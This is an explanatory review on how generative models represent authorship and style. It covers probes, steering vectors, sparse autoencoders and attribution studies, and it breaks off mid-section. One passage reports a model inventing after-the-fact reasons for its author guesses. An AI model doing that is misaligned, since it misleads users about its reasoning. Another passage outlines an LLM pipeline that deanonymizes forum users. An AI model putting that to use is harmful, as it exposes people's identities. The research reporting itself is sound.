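# Finding internal representations of authorship and style in generative models

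## What would it mean for a model to represent an author's or artist's style?

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of existing works to produce new text, images or music. Many of these models change their output when a prompt names an author or artist. A language model asked to describe a bus station in the style of Virginia Woolf writes long, drifting sentences. If an image model is asked for a harbour in the style of Claude Monet, it produces broken colour and soft edges. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, want to know what inside the model corresponds to the named person.

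A model might represent Virginia Woolf's style in several ways. It might have a single internal quantity that rises whenever her name or prose appears in the input, and that an engineer could turn up or down. It might instead have general quantities for features such as sentence length and punctuation, with her name determining the value of each. Or it might have only stored passages from her books, which it reproduces with small changes. Any of these could produce a passable pastiche, so researchers can't tell from the outputs alone which one the model uses.

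The answer also depends on how style is defined. In *Capturing Style in Author and Document Representation*, Terreau, Gourru and Velcin (2024) use a definition common in computational linguistics, in which style is every writing choice made without semantic information. Put simply, style is how someone writes, paints or composes, and content is what the work is about or depicts. Work on images tends to treat style as whatever persists across an artist's works. Terreau and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus definition, and they quote an earlier researcher on the "impossibility of drawing a clean line between meaning and style". For example, a sea story needs sailing words because of its subject, but word choice is also part of style.

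### How the models work

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Most language models are transformers, which *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes compactly. Each token starts as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer also contains attention, a mechanism that brings in information only from earlier tokens. At the first word of a paragraph, the numbers can therefore carry almost no evidence of who wrote it, but by the last word they can carry evidence from the whole paragraph.

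A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. During training, engineers add noise to real images and train a network, the denoiser, to predict it. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the denoiser uses to guide each step. In earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied model family, the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture takes in information from the words. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the same denoiser runs at every step, a layer produces a sequence of internal states for one picture, with coarse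 structure set early and detail late. An artist's name could have its effect in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers or elsewhere in the denoiser, and at some steps more than others.

### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers for each token, which define a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. If the model encodes a property linearly, moving along a particular direction changes that property. The idea that models encode many concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Most of the methods below rely on it, though Jørgensen and Hansen note that some researchers contest it.

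The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract averages. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and steering concepts, write it roughly as follows, where H⁺ holds activations from texts with the property and H⁻ activations from texts without it:

```
w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)
```

To detect the property in a new activation h, we compute the dot product h·w by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To steer the model, we add the vector during generation, so that h becomes h + αw, where α sets the strength. A vector used to steer is called a steering vector.

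A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from activations. A linear probe also computes h·w, then converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the probability is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. A probe trained to distinguish Woolf's texts from other people's performs authorship attribution, which means identifying who made a given work.

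Both methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Its starting point is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network packs more properties into its activations than it has dimensions, giving each property its own direction and using only a few at a time. An SAE is a small additional network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

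```
encode:  z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
decode:  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

Here z lists the strength of every dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of those strengths to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. In one common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A dictionary can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries of 73,728 entries for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

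A feature is a direction that some method has isolated and that seems to stand for one recognisable property. Its label is a guess made afterwards, usually by another language model, about what the texts or images that activate the feature most strongly have in common. Since all inputs share one dictionary of features, a writer's style need not have a feature of its own. It could be a style profile, a list of shared features with a strength for each.

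Researchers can also intervene on features. Jørgensen and Hansen encode the activation, set the strength of one feature to a chosen value, decode, and then add back the reconstruction error x − x̂ so that flaws in the SAE do not affect the result. Setting the strength to zero is an ablation. More generally, ablation means switching off a neuron, a feature or a layer to see what the output loses. Localisation means searching for the layers or neurons on which a property depends, usually by intervening in one place after another.

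### A direction that turns out to be the sea

A direction meant to represent an author can easily end up representing mostly the author's favourite subject. Suppose that activations contain just two numbers. The first is higher when sentences are shorter, and the second is higher when the text is about the sea. One author's texts average (3, 4), and a general collection of other people's texts averages (1, 1). The mean difference is (2, 3), so the sea contributes more to it than sentence length does. Adding this difference to the activations of a text about a tax office, at (1, 1), gives (3, 4), which represents both shorter sentences and the sea.

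The supposed author direction, (2, 3), also fails at detection, because it can give a stranger's text a higher score than the author's own. A stranger's long-winded account of a voyage, at (1, 4), has a dot product with (2, 3) of 2×1 + 3×4 = 14. The author's terse piece about a farm, at (3, 1), has a dot product of 2×3 + 3×1 = 9.

Choosing other people's texts that are also about the sea fixes this. Their average is then (1, 4), and the difference becomes (2, 0). The farm piece now scores 6 and the voyage scores 2, and adding the vector to the tax-office text gives (3, 1), which is still about tax.

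But matching removes only the differences the researcher thought to match. If the author wrote newspaper reports in the 1930s and the comparison texts are Victorian sea novels, the vector still includes differences of period and genre, on axes that the two-number picture leaves out. Also, (2, 0) is a direction for short sentences, which many other people write, so picking out one person probably takes a combination of traits.

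### Three tests of a represented style

The weakest useful claim is that a probe can read the style from a model's activations, meaning that it can pick out the person's works among works it was not trained on. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the person's works, but that information might be about a frequent subject, such as the sea, rather than style.

A stronger claim is that style can be separated from subject, period and genre. To support it, a probe or direction must still work when none of these reveals the author or artist, either because the compared works match on all three or because the test works treat subjects absent from the training examples. This is hard to show for text. Terreau and colleagues report earlier evidence that most author embeddings, which are numerical summaries of an author learned from texts, mainly follow topic, so a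 poem and a story about flowers land close together however different their sentences are. To counter this, they pull each document's representation towards a list of 300 stylistic measurements during training. They note that when those measurements have zero weight, the representations still predict the author well but fail to capture the measurements, so good attribution is weak evidence that a model represents style.

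The strongest claim is that the representation is causal, meaning that changing it changes the output as predicted. Adding the direction should introduce the person's traits, ablating it should remove them, and everything else (the subject, the grammar, other people's styles) should stay roughly the same. Predicting the change in advance matters because a large enough push along almost any direction changes the output somehow.

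For images, an attempt at separation is older than today's text-to-image models. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, treated style as texture. They took a network whose training task was recognising objects. Each of its layers has a set of filters that respond to local patterns, and for every pair of filters i and j they multiplied the two responses at each position k of the picture and added up the products:

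```
G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk
```

The resulting table, the Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. Gatys and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the image until its Gram matrices resembled a painting's and its higher-layer responses resembled a photograph's. They used this method to repaint a view of Tübingen in the styles of van Gogh, Munch and Kandinsky, among others. They conceded that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", since usually no image matches both perfectly. Nikulin and Novak (2016), in *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, found that the method works well on repetitive styles but less well on Renaissance and Baroque pictures, whose dramatic lighting varies across the canvas and averages out. A Gram matrix also describes a single painting, including details such as a blue night sky, whereas an artist's style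 has to hold across many paintings.

### Knowing a name, recognising a style, producing it

A model can encode facts about a writer without representing the writer's style. It might complete "Virginia Woolf wrote *Mrs*" with "Dalloway" and produce the phrase "stream of consciousness" when asked about her, and an internal direction that responds to her name might represent only such facts. Recognising her style is a different ability, which the model has if its activations on an unsigned passage of hers differ consistently from its activations on other people's prose. The model produces her style if its own output has the traits of her writing.

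A network can use different features to recognize text and to produce it. In two Gemma-2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens in the incoming text, from output features, which raise the probability of particular tokens in the model's output. To find output features, the researchers amplify a feature while the model processes the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the feature's associated tokens become. Few features score high in both roles. Input features are mostly in the first half of the layers, and output features are mostly in the last third.

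In one of their examples, a feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but turning it up has no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeats "school". Another feature, at layer 22, never fires on its associated words in the input, yet turning it up to the right strength makes the model write coherent sentences about hair. Similarly, a feature that fires on Woolf's semicolons may not be what makes a model write them.

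### What probes and sparse autoencoders can get wrong

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activations carry many traces of the input, and a classifier will use any that help, whether or not later layers use them. AxBench gives a sense of how large the gap between detection and use can be. Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model judged whether each output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, giving a combined score from 0 to 2.

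| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is nearly the best detector but close to useless for steering. This may be partly because a classifier's weights both point at the property and cancel noise that obscures it, so the best direction for telling two classes apart can differ from the direction in which the classes differ. Probe-style evidence predicts the effects of interventions poorly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ablated single SAE features and compared the actual effects with forecasts. Where there was an effect, forecasts from probes had the correct sign in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for forecasts from gradients, which measure how the output responds to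 a small change in the feature.

SAEs have drawn heavier criticism, partly because they do worse than a plain difference of averages on both AxBench tasks, as the table shows. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, including hard conditions such as few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Adding SAE probes to ordinary methods brought no gain on average, and simple logistic regression on the raw activations did better than SAE features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains from a newer design on the same 113 datasets.

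Other results concern whether the features are real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) summarises a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who trained the same SAE repeatedly from different random starting points and found only about 30% of features in common. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE at random values so that training could not change them. These partly frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and scored slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

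The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, but the recovered features were nearly always the common ones. This bias toward common features is probably the most worrying result for style. One painter's habits are rare in a training set compared with "outdoor scene" or "portrait", so an SAE could easily miss them even if the model encodes them.

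The first reply from defenders of SAEs is that the steering tests used badly chosen features. Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores and reached 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma model. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 there for SAEs and 0.602 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Selection explains only part of the gain, since Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features already scored 0.293. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by comparing when each one fires with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and they also came close to LoRA. Dropping the output score from their pipeline made little difference, which surprised them and fits poorly with the emphasis that Arad and colleagues put on it.

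*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers another adjustment. An SAE often splits one concept across several similar features, so selecting only those with the highest statistical scores leaves out others that steer about as well. If any of these accounts is right, the original scores understated what SAEs can do. Prompting still performs much better, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

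The second reply, from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, is that SAEs should be used to find concepts that nobody has named yet. Peng and colleagues observe that the negative results all concern concepts that the researcher named in advance. SAEs are at a disadvantage there because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. A probe with good comparison images may therefore be the better tool for testing whether a model represents Monet's style, which is a known concept. SAEs are more useful for finding out which traits make up the model's version of that style, because they can supply a list of candidates.

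Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach a related position from theory. They derive the SAE training objective from a statistical model in which each text or image is a mixture of themes, and conclude that features are components of that mixture and need not work as individual controls on a model's output. They use the method to track changes of theme across periods in Japanese woodblock prints. The mixture view fits the idea of a style profile, but a tool that sorts works by theme may pick out subject matter, such as the sea, instead of style.

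Neither reply resolves the problem raised by the random baselines. If an SAE with frozen random parts scores nearly as high on interpretability as a fully trained one, a persuasive label on a feature is poor evidence that the model uses that feature. A claim to have found a style feature needs support from an intervention on that feature, and preferably from a second SAE that finds the same feature after training from a different starting point.

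### Retrieval and recombination

A style could pass all three tests without our knowing whether the model produces it by retrieval or recombination. In retrieval, the model reproduces stored material from particular training works. In recombination, it combines traits learned across many works, possibly in a combination that occurs in none of them. A steering vector for Woolf might make phrases from *Mrs Dalloway* more likely, which would be retrieval, or it might lengthen the sentences and add semicolons, which would be recombination.

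The toy example suggests looking at generated text that combines an author's style with a new subject. If every text by the sea author sits near (3, 4), a generated text at (3, 1), with the author's short sentences but about a tax office, cannot be a copy of any of them, although it could still contain copied phrases. Working out which training works caused a given output is training-data attribution, a different task from authorship attribution. A convincing generated imitation of Woolf may depend more on her imitators, or on critics who quote her at length, than on her novels.

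## Can language models tell who wrote a text, and where does that show inside them?

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest language model, and asked who had written them. The model named her. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her account of the test in that online magazine, covers several other texts and two rival chatbots:

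| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy fiction | Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay | Piper | Piper | not given |

To rule out leaks from her account, Piper used a private mode with memory switched off, repeated the test through Anthropic's API, and had a friend run it on another computer. The model gave the same answer each time.

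Topic and genre explain some of this. Relatively few people write political columns of that kind, and Piper has published on education, the subject of the progress report. The college essay mentions competitive debating, which she concedes may have helped. The fantasy fiction is probably the best test, since she has never published in that genre. The model needed about 500 words of it to identify her.

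It also matters how often the model names Piper for other people's writing. One of her readers suspected that it does so a lot, because she has played this guessing game with AI models before and the training data may link her name with the question itself. When Piper tested her friends' writing, Claude could not name friends who publish little. But for one friend's messages in a chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper, and for further passages it guessed other mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their friends. Friends also share favourite subjects, which would produce the same near misses.

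The models' own explanations don't help decide between these accounts. Claude justified one answer by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film under review, which Piper doubts. She concludes that the models invent such reasons afterwards.

Other people who tried the test on their own prose got mixed results. Some minor writers found that Opus 4.7 named them from a couple of paragraphs on subjects they had rarely written about. For another person, the model failed as often as it succeeded, and it succeeded mostly on texts about that person's usual subjects. The next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and no longer correctly named some people whom Opus 4.7 had identified. Later training may have taught the model to withhold names, or the model may have become worse at the task, and we can't tell which from a wrong answer.

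*Truesight*, a proposed benchmark for this ability, suggests getting around refusals by giving the model a fixed list of authors and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, instead of asking an open question. The proposal also calls for masking names and places, paraphrasing the text, testing the same writer in several genres, and recruiting writers whose work has never been online. It has no results yet, but its controls are a fair list of what the informal tests leave out.

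### How far facts alone can go

A model can also identify people with very little help from style. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and the research programme MATS, started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts as a profile of facts and interests, with names and links removed. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Style can't have contributed much, because the agent worked from the profile rather than the user's own prose.

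The team's larger experiments use a similar method. One model extracts a profile from each account, a program converts the profiles to embeddings and finds the closest ones, and a stronger model compares the candidates. In a search of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, this procedure linked 45.1% of LinkedIn profiles to the correct account at a threshold where 99% of guesses were right. The team's baseline, adapted from an older attack, linked 0.1%.

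The extracting model may record writing style, along with demographics, interests and incidental disclosures, but a remark like "never capitalizes sentences" captures very little of someone's style. In one experiment without even such remarks, Lermen and colleagues reduced Reddit users' posts to the films they had discussed, with ratings and dates, and tried to match each user's activity in one film forum with their activity in others. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of users overall and 48.1% of those with ten or more films in common.

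These results depend almost entirely on facts and tastes, so we can't tell from them how well a model could identify an author from style alone. They also make the informal tests harder to interpret, because a chatbot that names the author of a column might be combining opinions, subjects and background in the same way, and relying only slightly on sentence rhythm.

### Why predicting the next word rewards guessing the author

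Developers train language models to predict the next token and usually have no reason to train them to name authors. *Truesight* argues that they learn something close to it anyway, because who is writing strongly affects which words come next. We can write this as a sum over possible authors a:

```
p(next | text) = Σ_a p(a | text) × p(next | text, a)
```

Suppose there are only two authors, and at a certain kind of pause the first uses a semicolon 20% of the time and the second 2%. Without evidence about who is writing, a model should treat the two as equally likely and give the semicolon a probability of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. If the preceding paragraph makes the first author 90% likely, the best prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182. When the first author is writing, this is much closer to the true rate, and training rewards the improvement.

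The argument holds even if the model infers only the type of writer and not the writer's name. If a thousand bloggers use semicolons in the same way, the model predicts just as well by inferring that the writer is a blogger of that type. We would expect this kind of inference to produce near misses like Piper's, in which the model named someone from the right circle of friends. The argument also doesn't establish what form the inference takes inside the network, which could approximate the sum without computing a separate quantity for each author, or for any author.

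### One small model per author

The argument assumes that text becomes easier to predict once a model is adapted to its author. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested this at Dartmouth College with eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each author they held out one book and trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 643,041 tokens from the others. They then measured how well every model predicted every held-out book, using cross-entropy loss:

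```
loss = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens)
```

A model's loss is lower when it gives the actual words higher probabilities. Stropkay and colleagues stopped training each model when its loss on its own training text fell to 3.0, which corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. They used the same threshold for every model so that none would do best in every comparison just because it was better trained.

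The researchers repeated the procedure ten times with different held-out books and samples. Every time, the model trained on an author's other books had the lowest loss on the held-out book, so picking the model with the lowest loss always identified the right author. But there were only eight candidates, and an author's books often share a setting and period, and sometimes characters. To see what the models relied on, the researchers trained new models on altered versions of the texts.

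| What remained in the text | Authors reliably distinguished |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", carry little information about a text's subject. They were enough for most of these authors, though the models did significantly worse with them than with the full text. Sequences of grammatical categories were not enough for most authors, and their average effect across authors was not statistically reliable.

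The best control for topic comes from the *Oz* children's books. Baum began the series and Thompson continued it, so their models were trained on stories about the same imaginary country. The fifteenth book first appeared under Baum's name, but scholars now attribute it to Thompson, and Thompson's model predicted it better. The researchers then tested one non-Oz book by each author. The correct author's model again had the lower loss, although each model was trained only on its author's Oz books. This meets the earlier requirement that a test of style should work on unfamiliar subjects, but only for two authors and one book each.

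The team's measure of distance between two authors needs more caution. It is the average extra loss when each author's model processes the other's book instead of one by its own author. Baum and Thompson come out close together, which Stropkay and colleagues attribute to similar styles. However, both sets of books are about Oz, and that would bring them together anyway.

The experiment supports the premise that sensitivity to the author helps a model predict text. It can't show how a general model stores authors, because each of these networks learned from only one author and didn't have to distinguish that author from anyone else. Stropkay and colleagues ask whether a single model could represent many authors as vectors.

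### Naming a novelist from one sentence

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, used general models and much shorter texts. They took sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 English novels by 27 authors and fine-tuned several models to output the author's name. The two best were Llama-3 8B, a text generator from Meta, and Flan-T5 XL, a Google model with separate parts for encoding the input and generating the output. Both named the right author more than half the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

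For each author, the researchers kept one novel out of training. Accuracy on these withheld novels was lower, though still about 6.5 times the random rate, so some of what the models had learned was specific to individual novels. Genre could still help identify the author of a withheld novel. H. Rider Haggard's three books in the collection, for example, are all African adventures and share characters.

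Language models are trained on many copies of famous novels, so they may also identify a sentence's author from memorised text rather than style. To check, Hicke and Mimno asked the models to name authors before any fine-tuning. Flan-T5 got only one sentence right in the whole author test set. Llama-3 got 33% right and did better on more famous authors, as measured by the length of their Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65). It correctly attributed 88% of Dickens's sentences but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist who is now much less read.

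After fine-tuning, accuracy no longer correlated with fame. Llama-3's accuracy rose to 62% on Corelli and fell to 44% on Dickens. Of the 134 Dickens sentences it got right after fine-tuning, it had also got 133 right before. Hicke and Mimno infer that Llama-3 draws partly on memorised text and that Flan-T5 learns the authors' styles during fine-tuning.

Hicke and Mimno count a correct name from Llama-3 as a sign of memorisation because they think an untuned model is unlikely to have a stylistic profile of each author. Piper's results with unpublished text make that assumption less safe, at least for newer and larger models. An author's fame doesn't help distinguish memorisation from recognition of style, because a famous author's books appear more often in the training data, which helps a model memorise them and also gives it more prose to learn the style from. Separating the two would require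 new, unpublished writing by famous people, which is roughly what Piper supplied for one person.

### Which cues the classifiers use

To find out which cues mattered, Hicke and Mimno altered the sentences and tested the models on the withheld novels. Masking proper nouns had a fairly small effect, lowering accuracy by about 9% for Llama-3 and about 4% for Flan-T5, averaged over author and genre tests. Word order mattered a great deal. When the words were shuffled, Flan-T5 did worse than a simple classifier that only counts words. Removing punctuation and capital letters slightly reduced accuracy on authors but had almost no effect on genre.

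Since the 1960s, scholars who attribute texts by counting words have favoured function words. Masking them greatly worsened both models' performance, but masking the same number of random words worsened it slightly more, so function words had no special importance here. One weakness is that Hicke and Mimno altered only the test sentences, whereas the Dartmouth team trained new models on altered text. A model that has never seen scrambled or masked sentences may do badly on them because they are unfamiliar, even if they preserve the author's style.

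They also looked inside the fine-tuned Flan-T5, but not Llama-3, because the compressed version they used did not expose the necessary numbers. One analysis used cross-attention, which shows how strongly each input word feeds into the name the model outputs. When the correct author was a woman, the most distinctive words were "her" and "she". For men, the distinctive pronouns were "we", "us", "our" and "his". This may reflect writing style, but it could equally reflect who the novels are about.

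Hicke and Mimno also averaged the internal representation of each word over all of an author's sentences, to capture how that author uses it. The fine-tuned model was better at naming authors whose usage differed more from the average, and authors whose usage stayed consistent between training and test sentences. Both results are correlations over 27 authors. They fit the idea that the model relies on how an author uses ordinary words, but they don't isolate a direction for an author or show what would happen if someone changed it.

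Language models seem able to identify genre before they can identify authors. Before fine-tuning, Flan-T5 picked the right genre out of five for 44% of sentences in a separate set of novels, although it could name almost no authors. So when a model does identify an author, it may be relying partly on genre.

### Readable at every layer, used at different depths

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) looked further inside the network. They studied encoders, which turn a text into numbers for comparison and do not write. These encoders had been trained for attribution. Given an extract from a scholarly paper, they were meant to score another extract by the same team of co-authors above one by a different team. All of them started from the same pretrained model, ModernBERT, and learned from the same data, but they differed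 in how they compared two texts.

One version uses mean pooling, which averages the activations of all the tokens in each text and compares the two averages. Another uses late interaction, which finds the most similar token in the second text for each token in the first and adds up the similarities:

```
score = Σ_i max_j cos(h_i, h'_j)
```

Here h_i and h'_j are the activations of individual tokens in the two texts, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. A third version does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table also includes a control, E5, which is a general search encoder not trained on authorship. The second column gives the share of correct matches that reach the top 20 results, and the third gives the share of the variation in average word length that a linear probe explains.

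| Encoder | Matches in top 20 | Word-length probe (R²) | Consolidation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.575 | 10 |
| Late interaction | 0.485 | 0.580 | 16 |
| Late interaction, token pairs | 0.497 | 0.579 | 15 |
| E5 (control) | 0.167 | 0.576 | not tested |

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four encoders to predict nine kinds of stylistic measurement, including punctuation, sentence length and the frequency of function words. The results were nearly the same in all four encoders, even though late interaction finds four times as many matches. These properties are evidently readable in ModernBERT before any training on authorship, so their presence can't explain why one encoder attributes texts so much better than another.

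To find out where the encoders use authorship, the researchers used an extract, a true match by the same author, and a wrong candidate by a different author. While the encoder processed the wrong candidate, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the true match and let the remaining layers run. They then checked whether the encoder again ranked the true match higher. The consolidation layer was the first layer where this correct ranking returned in more than 75% of cases. It was layer 10 with mean pooling and layers 15 and 16 with late interaction.

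The researchers attribute the gap to how training corrects each encoder. With mean pooling over m tokens, every token receives 1/m of the correction, whether or not it carries information about the author. The encoder therefore has to encode authorship in the average of all the tokens, and does so by the middle layers. With late interaction, only the tokens that produced the best matches receive a correction, so the encoder can keep refining individual tokens into the upper layers. Early in training, the late-interaction encoder relied on layers 5 to 10, probably matching identical words as a shortcut, but it later stopped doing so.

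I would not treat the layer numbers as exact locations.

Replacing the activations of every token would give the later layers exactly what they receive for the true match, so recovery would be complete at any depth. The reported curves imply that some of the wrong candidate's information remains, but the description of the method doesn't make clear which part. The difference between the scoring methods is more informative than the position of either one.

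The test controls for topic better than most attribution work does. The true match always comes from a different paper, and the wrong candidate normally comes from the same academic field as the first extract. To make the task harder, the researchers took the true match from a different field in 48 of the 148 test cases, while keeping the wrong candidate in the same field. Late interaction failed in 4.2% of these cases and mean pooling in 12.5%. However, the "author" here is a team, which may carry its terminology and methods from one field to another. When the wrong candidate shared at least one author with the first extract, the encoders failed in 34–44% of cases.

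None of this transfers directly to a generative model. A generator learns to predict tokens and has no scoring rule for comparing two texts, so the depth at which it uses authorship, if there is one, could be quite different. The StyleVector paper, whose steering method is covered in the next section, also probes a generator layer by layer.

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) controls for topic in another way. It uses a book by Stéphane Tufféry that retells one Paris bus journey in many styles, and 96 passages each from Proust, Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. Three language models rewrote 96 of the bus stories in the style of each novelist. The researchers then embedded all the texts with thirteen embedding models. Passages by the same novelist lay close together even when their subjects differed. The imitations overlapped heavily, as we would expect from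 their common subject, but not completely. The imitations of Céline were the most clearly separated.

The closeness of each novelist's original passages may not reflect style alone, because all 96 come from a single book and share its cast and setting. The imitations are a fairer test because they all describe the same bus journey. A separate classifier, trained on short runs of characters from the original novels, assigned 66% of the imitations to the intended author, where chance is 33%. It scored 97% on unseen passages from the novels. Some of each style evidently carries over into the imitations, although a rewriting model might also import a novelist's typical names or places.

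### Do authors have separate sets of features?

Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, found that shared features, like those in a style profile, explain much of an attribution encoder's behavior. They grouped forum users whom the encoder placed close together, then had language models describe the writing in each group, which produced 1,470 descriptions such as "passive voice" and "rhetorical questions".

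To explain a new text, the method finds the nearest groups and lists their typical descriptions. Similarity scores computed from the groups alone correlated at 0.79 with the encoder's own scores, compared with 0.2–0.4 for methods that began with a ready-made list of styles. Human judges preferred the matching descriptions to unrelated ones in 72% of cases. But the descriptions include "mathematical equations" and "customizable recipe options", so the profiles reflect subject matter as well as style.

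Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) reach a different conclusion for computer code in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*. They fine-tuned seven models to identify who wrote a piece of code, using about 12,000 samples by 463 developers from six collections. The best model, DeepSeek-Coder, scored 96–100% on five of the collections. The researchers then used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributed to a prediction, and kept the top 30% of tokens for each sample. These sets overlapped by 84–94% between samples by the same developer.

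Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that the models learn "orthogonal" styles, meaning a distinct set of features for each developer. Their evidence for differences between developers is plots in which each developer's samples form a cluster, and word clouds in which one developer's most prominent token is `int` and another's is the comment marker `//`, though many programmers use both. The 84–94% would mean more next to the same percentage for samples by different developers. The "features" are also tokens in the input, not directions inside the network, and the important tokens for one developer vary from model to model, partly because the models split code into tokens differently.

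They also compared the similarity of samples by the same developer with that of samples by different developers. Their measure runs from 0, when the two distributions of similarity are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It was 0.99 for one collection of Java files from GitHub. Good separation is not surprising, since the researchers had trained the model to tell these developers apart. A developer's GitHub files may well come from the same few projects, which would also make them easier to separate.

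LeetCode, a site where people solve programming problems, gives a harder test because many developers solve the same problem and their solutions are short. Separation there was 0.67, and DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy was 74%. Among the samples that the models got wrong, separation was close to zero (0.016), and the developers had often written nearly identical solutions.

On LeetCode, the models averaged 94% accuracy for C# but only 64% for C++, even though C++ had far more samples. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this to greater variety of style in C#. A simpler explanation is that only four developers in the collection used C#, compared with 142 who used C++, so a model that recognises C# can rule out nearly everyone else.

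The most direct evidence that these models use style comes from rewriting the code. The team had GPT-4o rewrite LeetCode solutions in 28 ways, such as renaming variables, changing the type of loop or removing comments, and kept 35,498 versions that still solved the problem. DeepSeek-Coder switched to a wrong author for 29% of the versions it was given, and CodeBERT, a much smaller model, did so for 18%. The rewrites solved the same problems as the originals, so these errors must come from the changes in coding style.

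### A difference in the activations that hardly shows in the text

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. They averaged the model's activations over each text as it wrote and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. At layer 18, the probe was 96.8% accurate in cross-validation and classified all 54 held-out texts correctly. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 50%.

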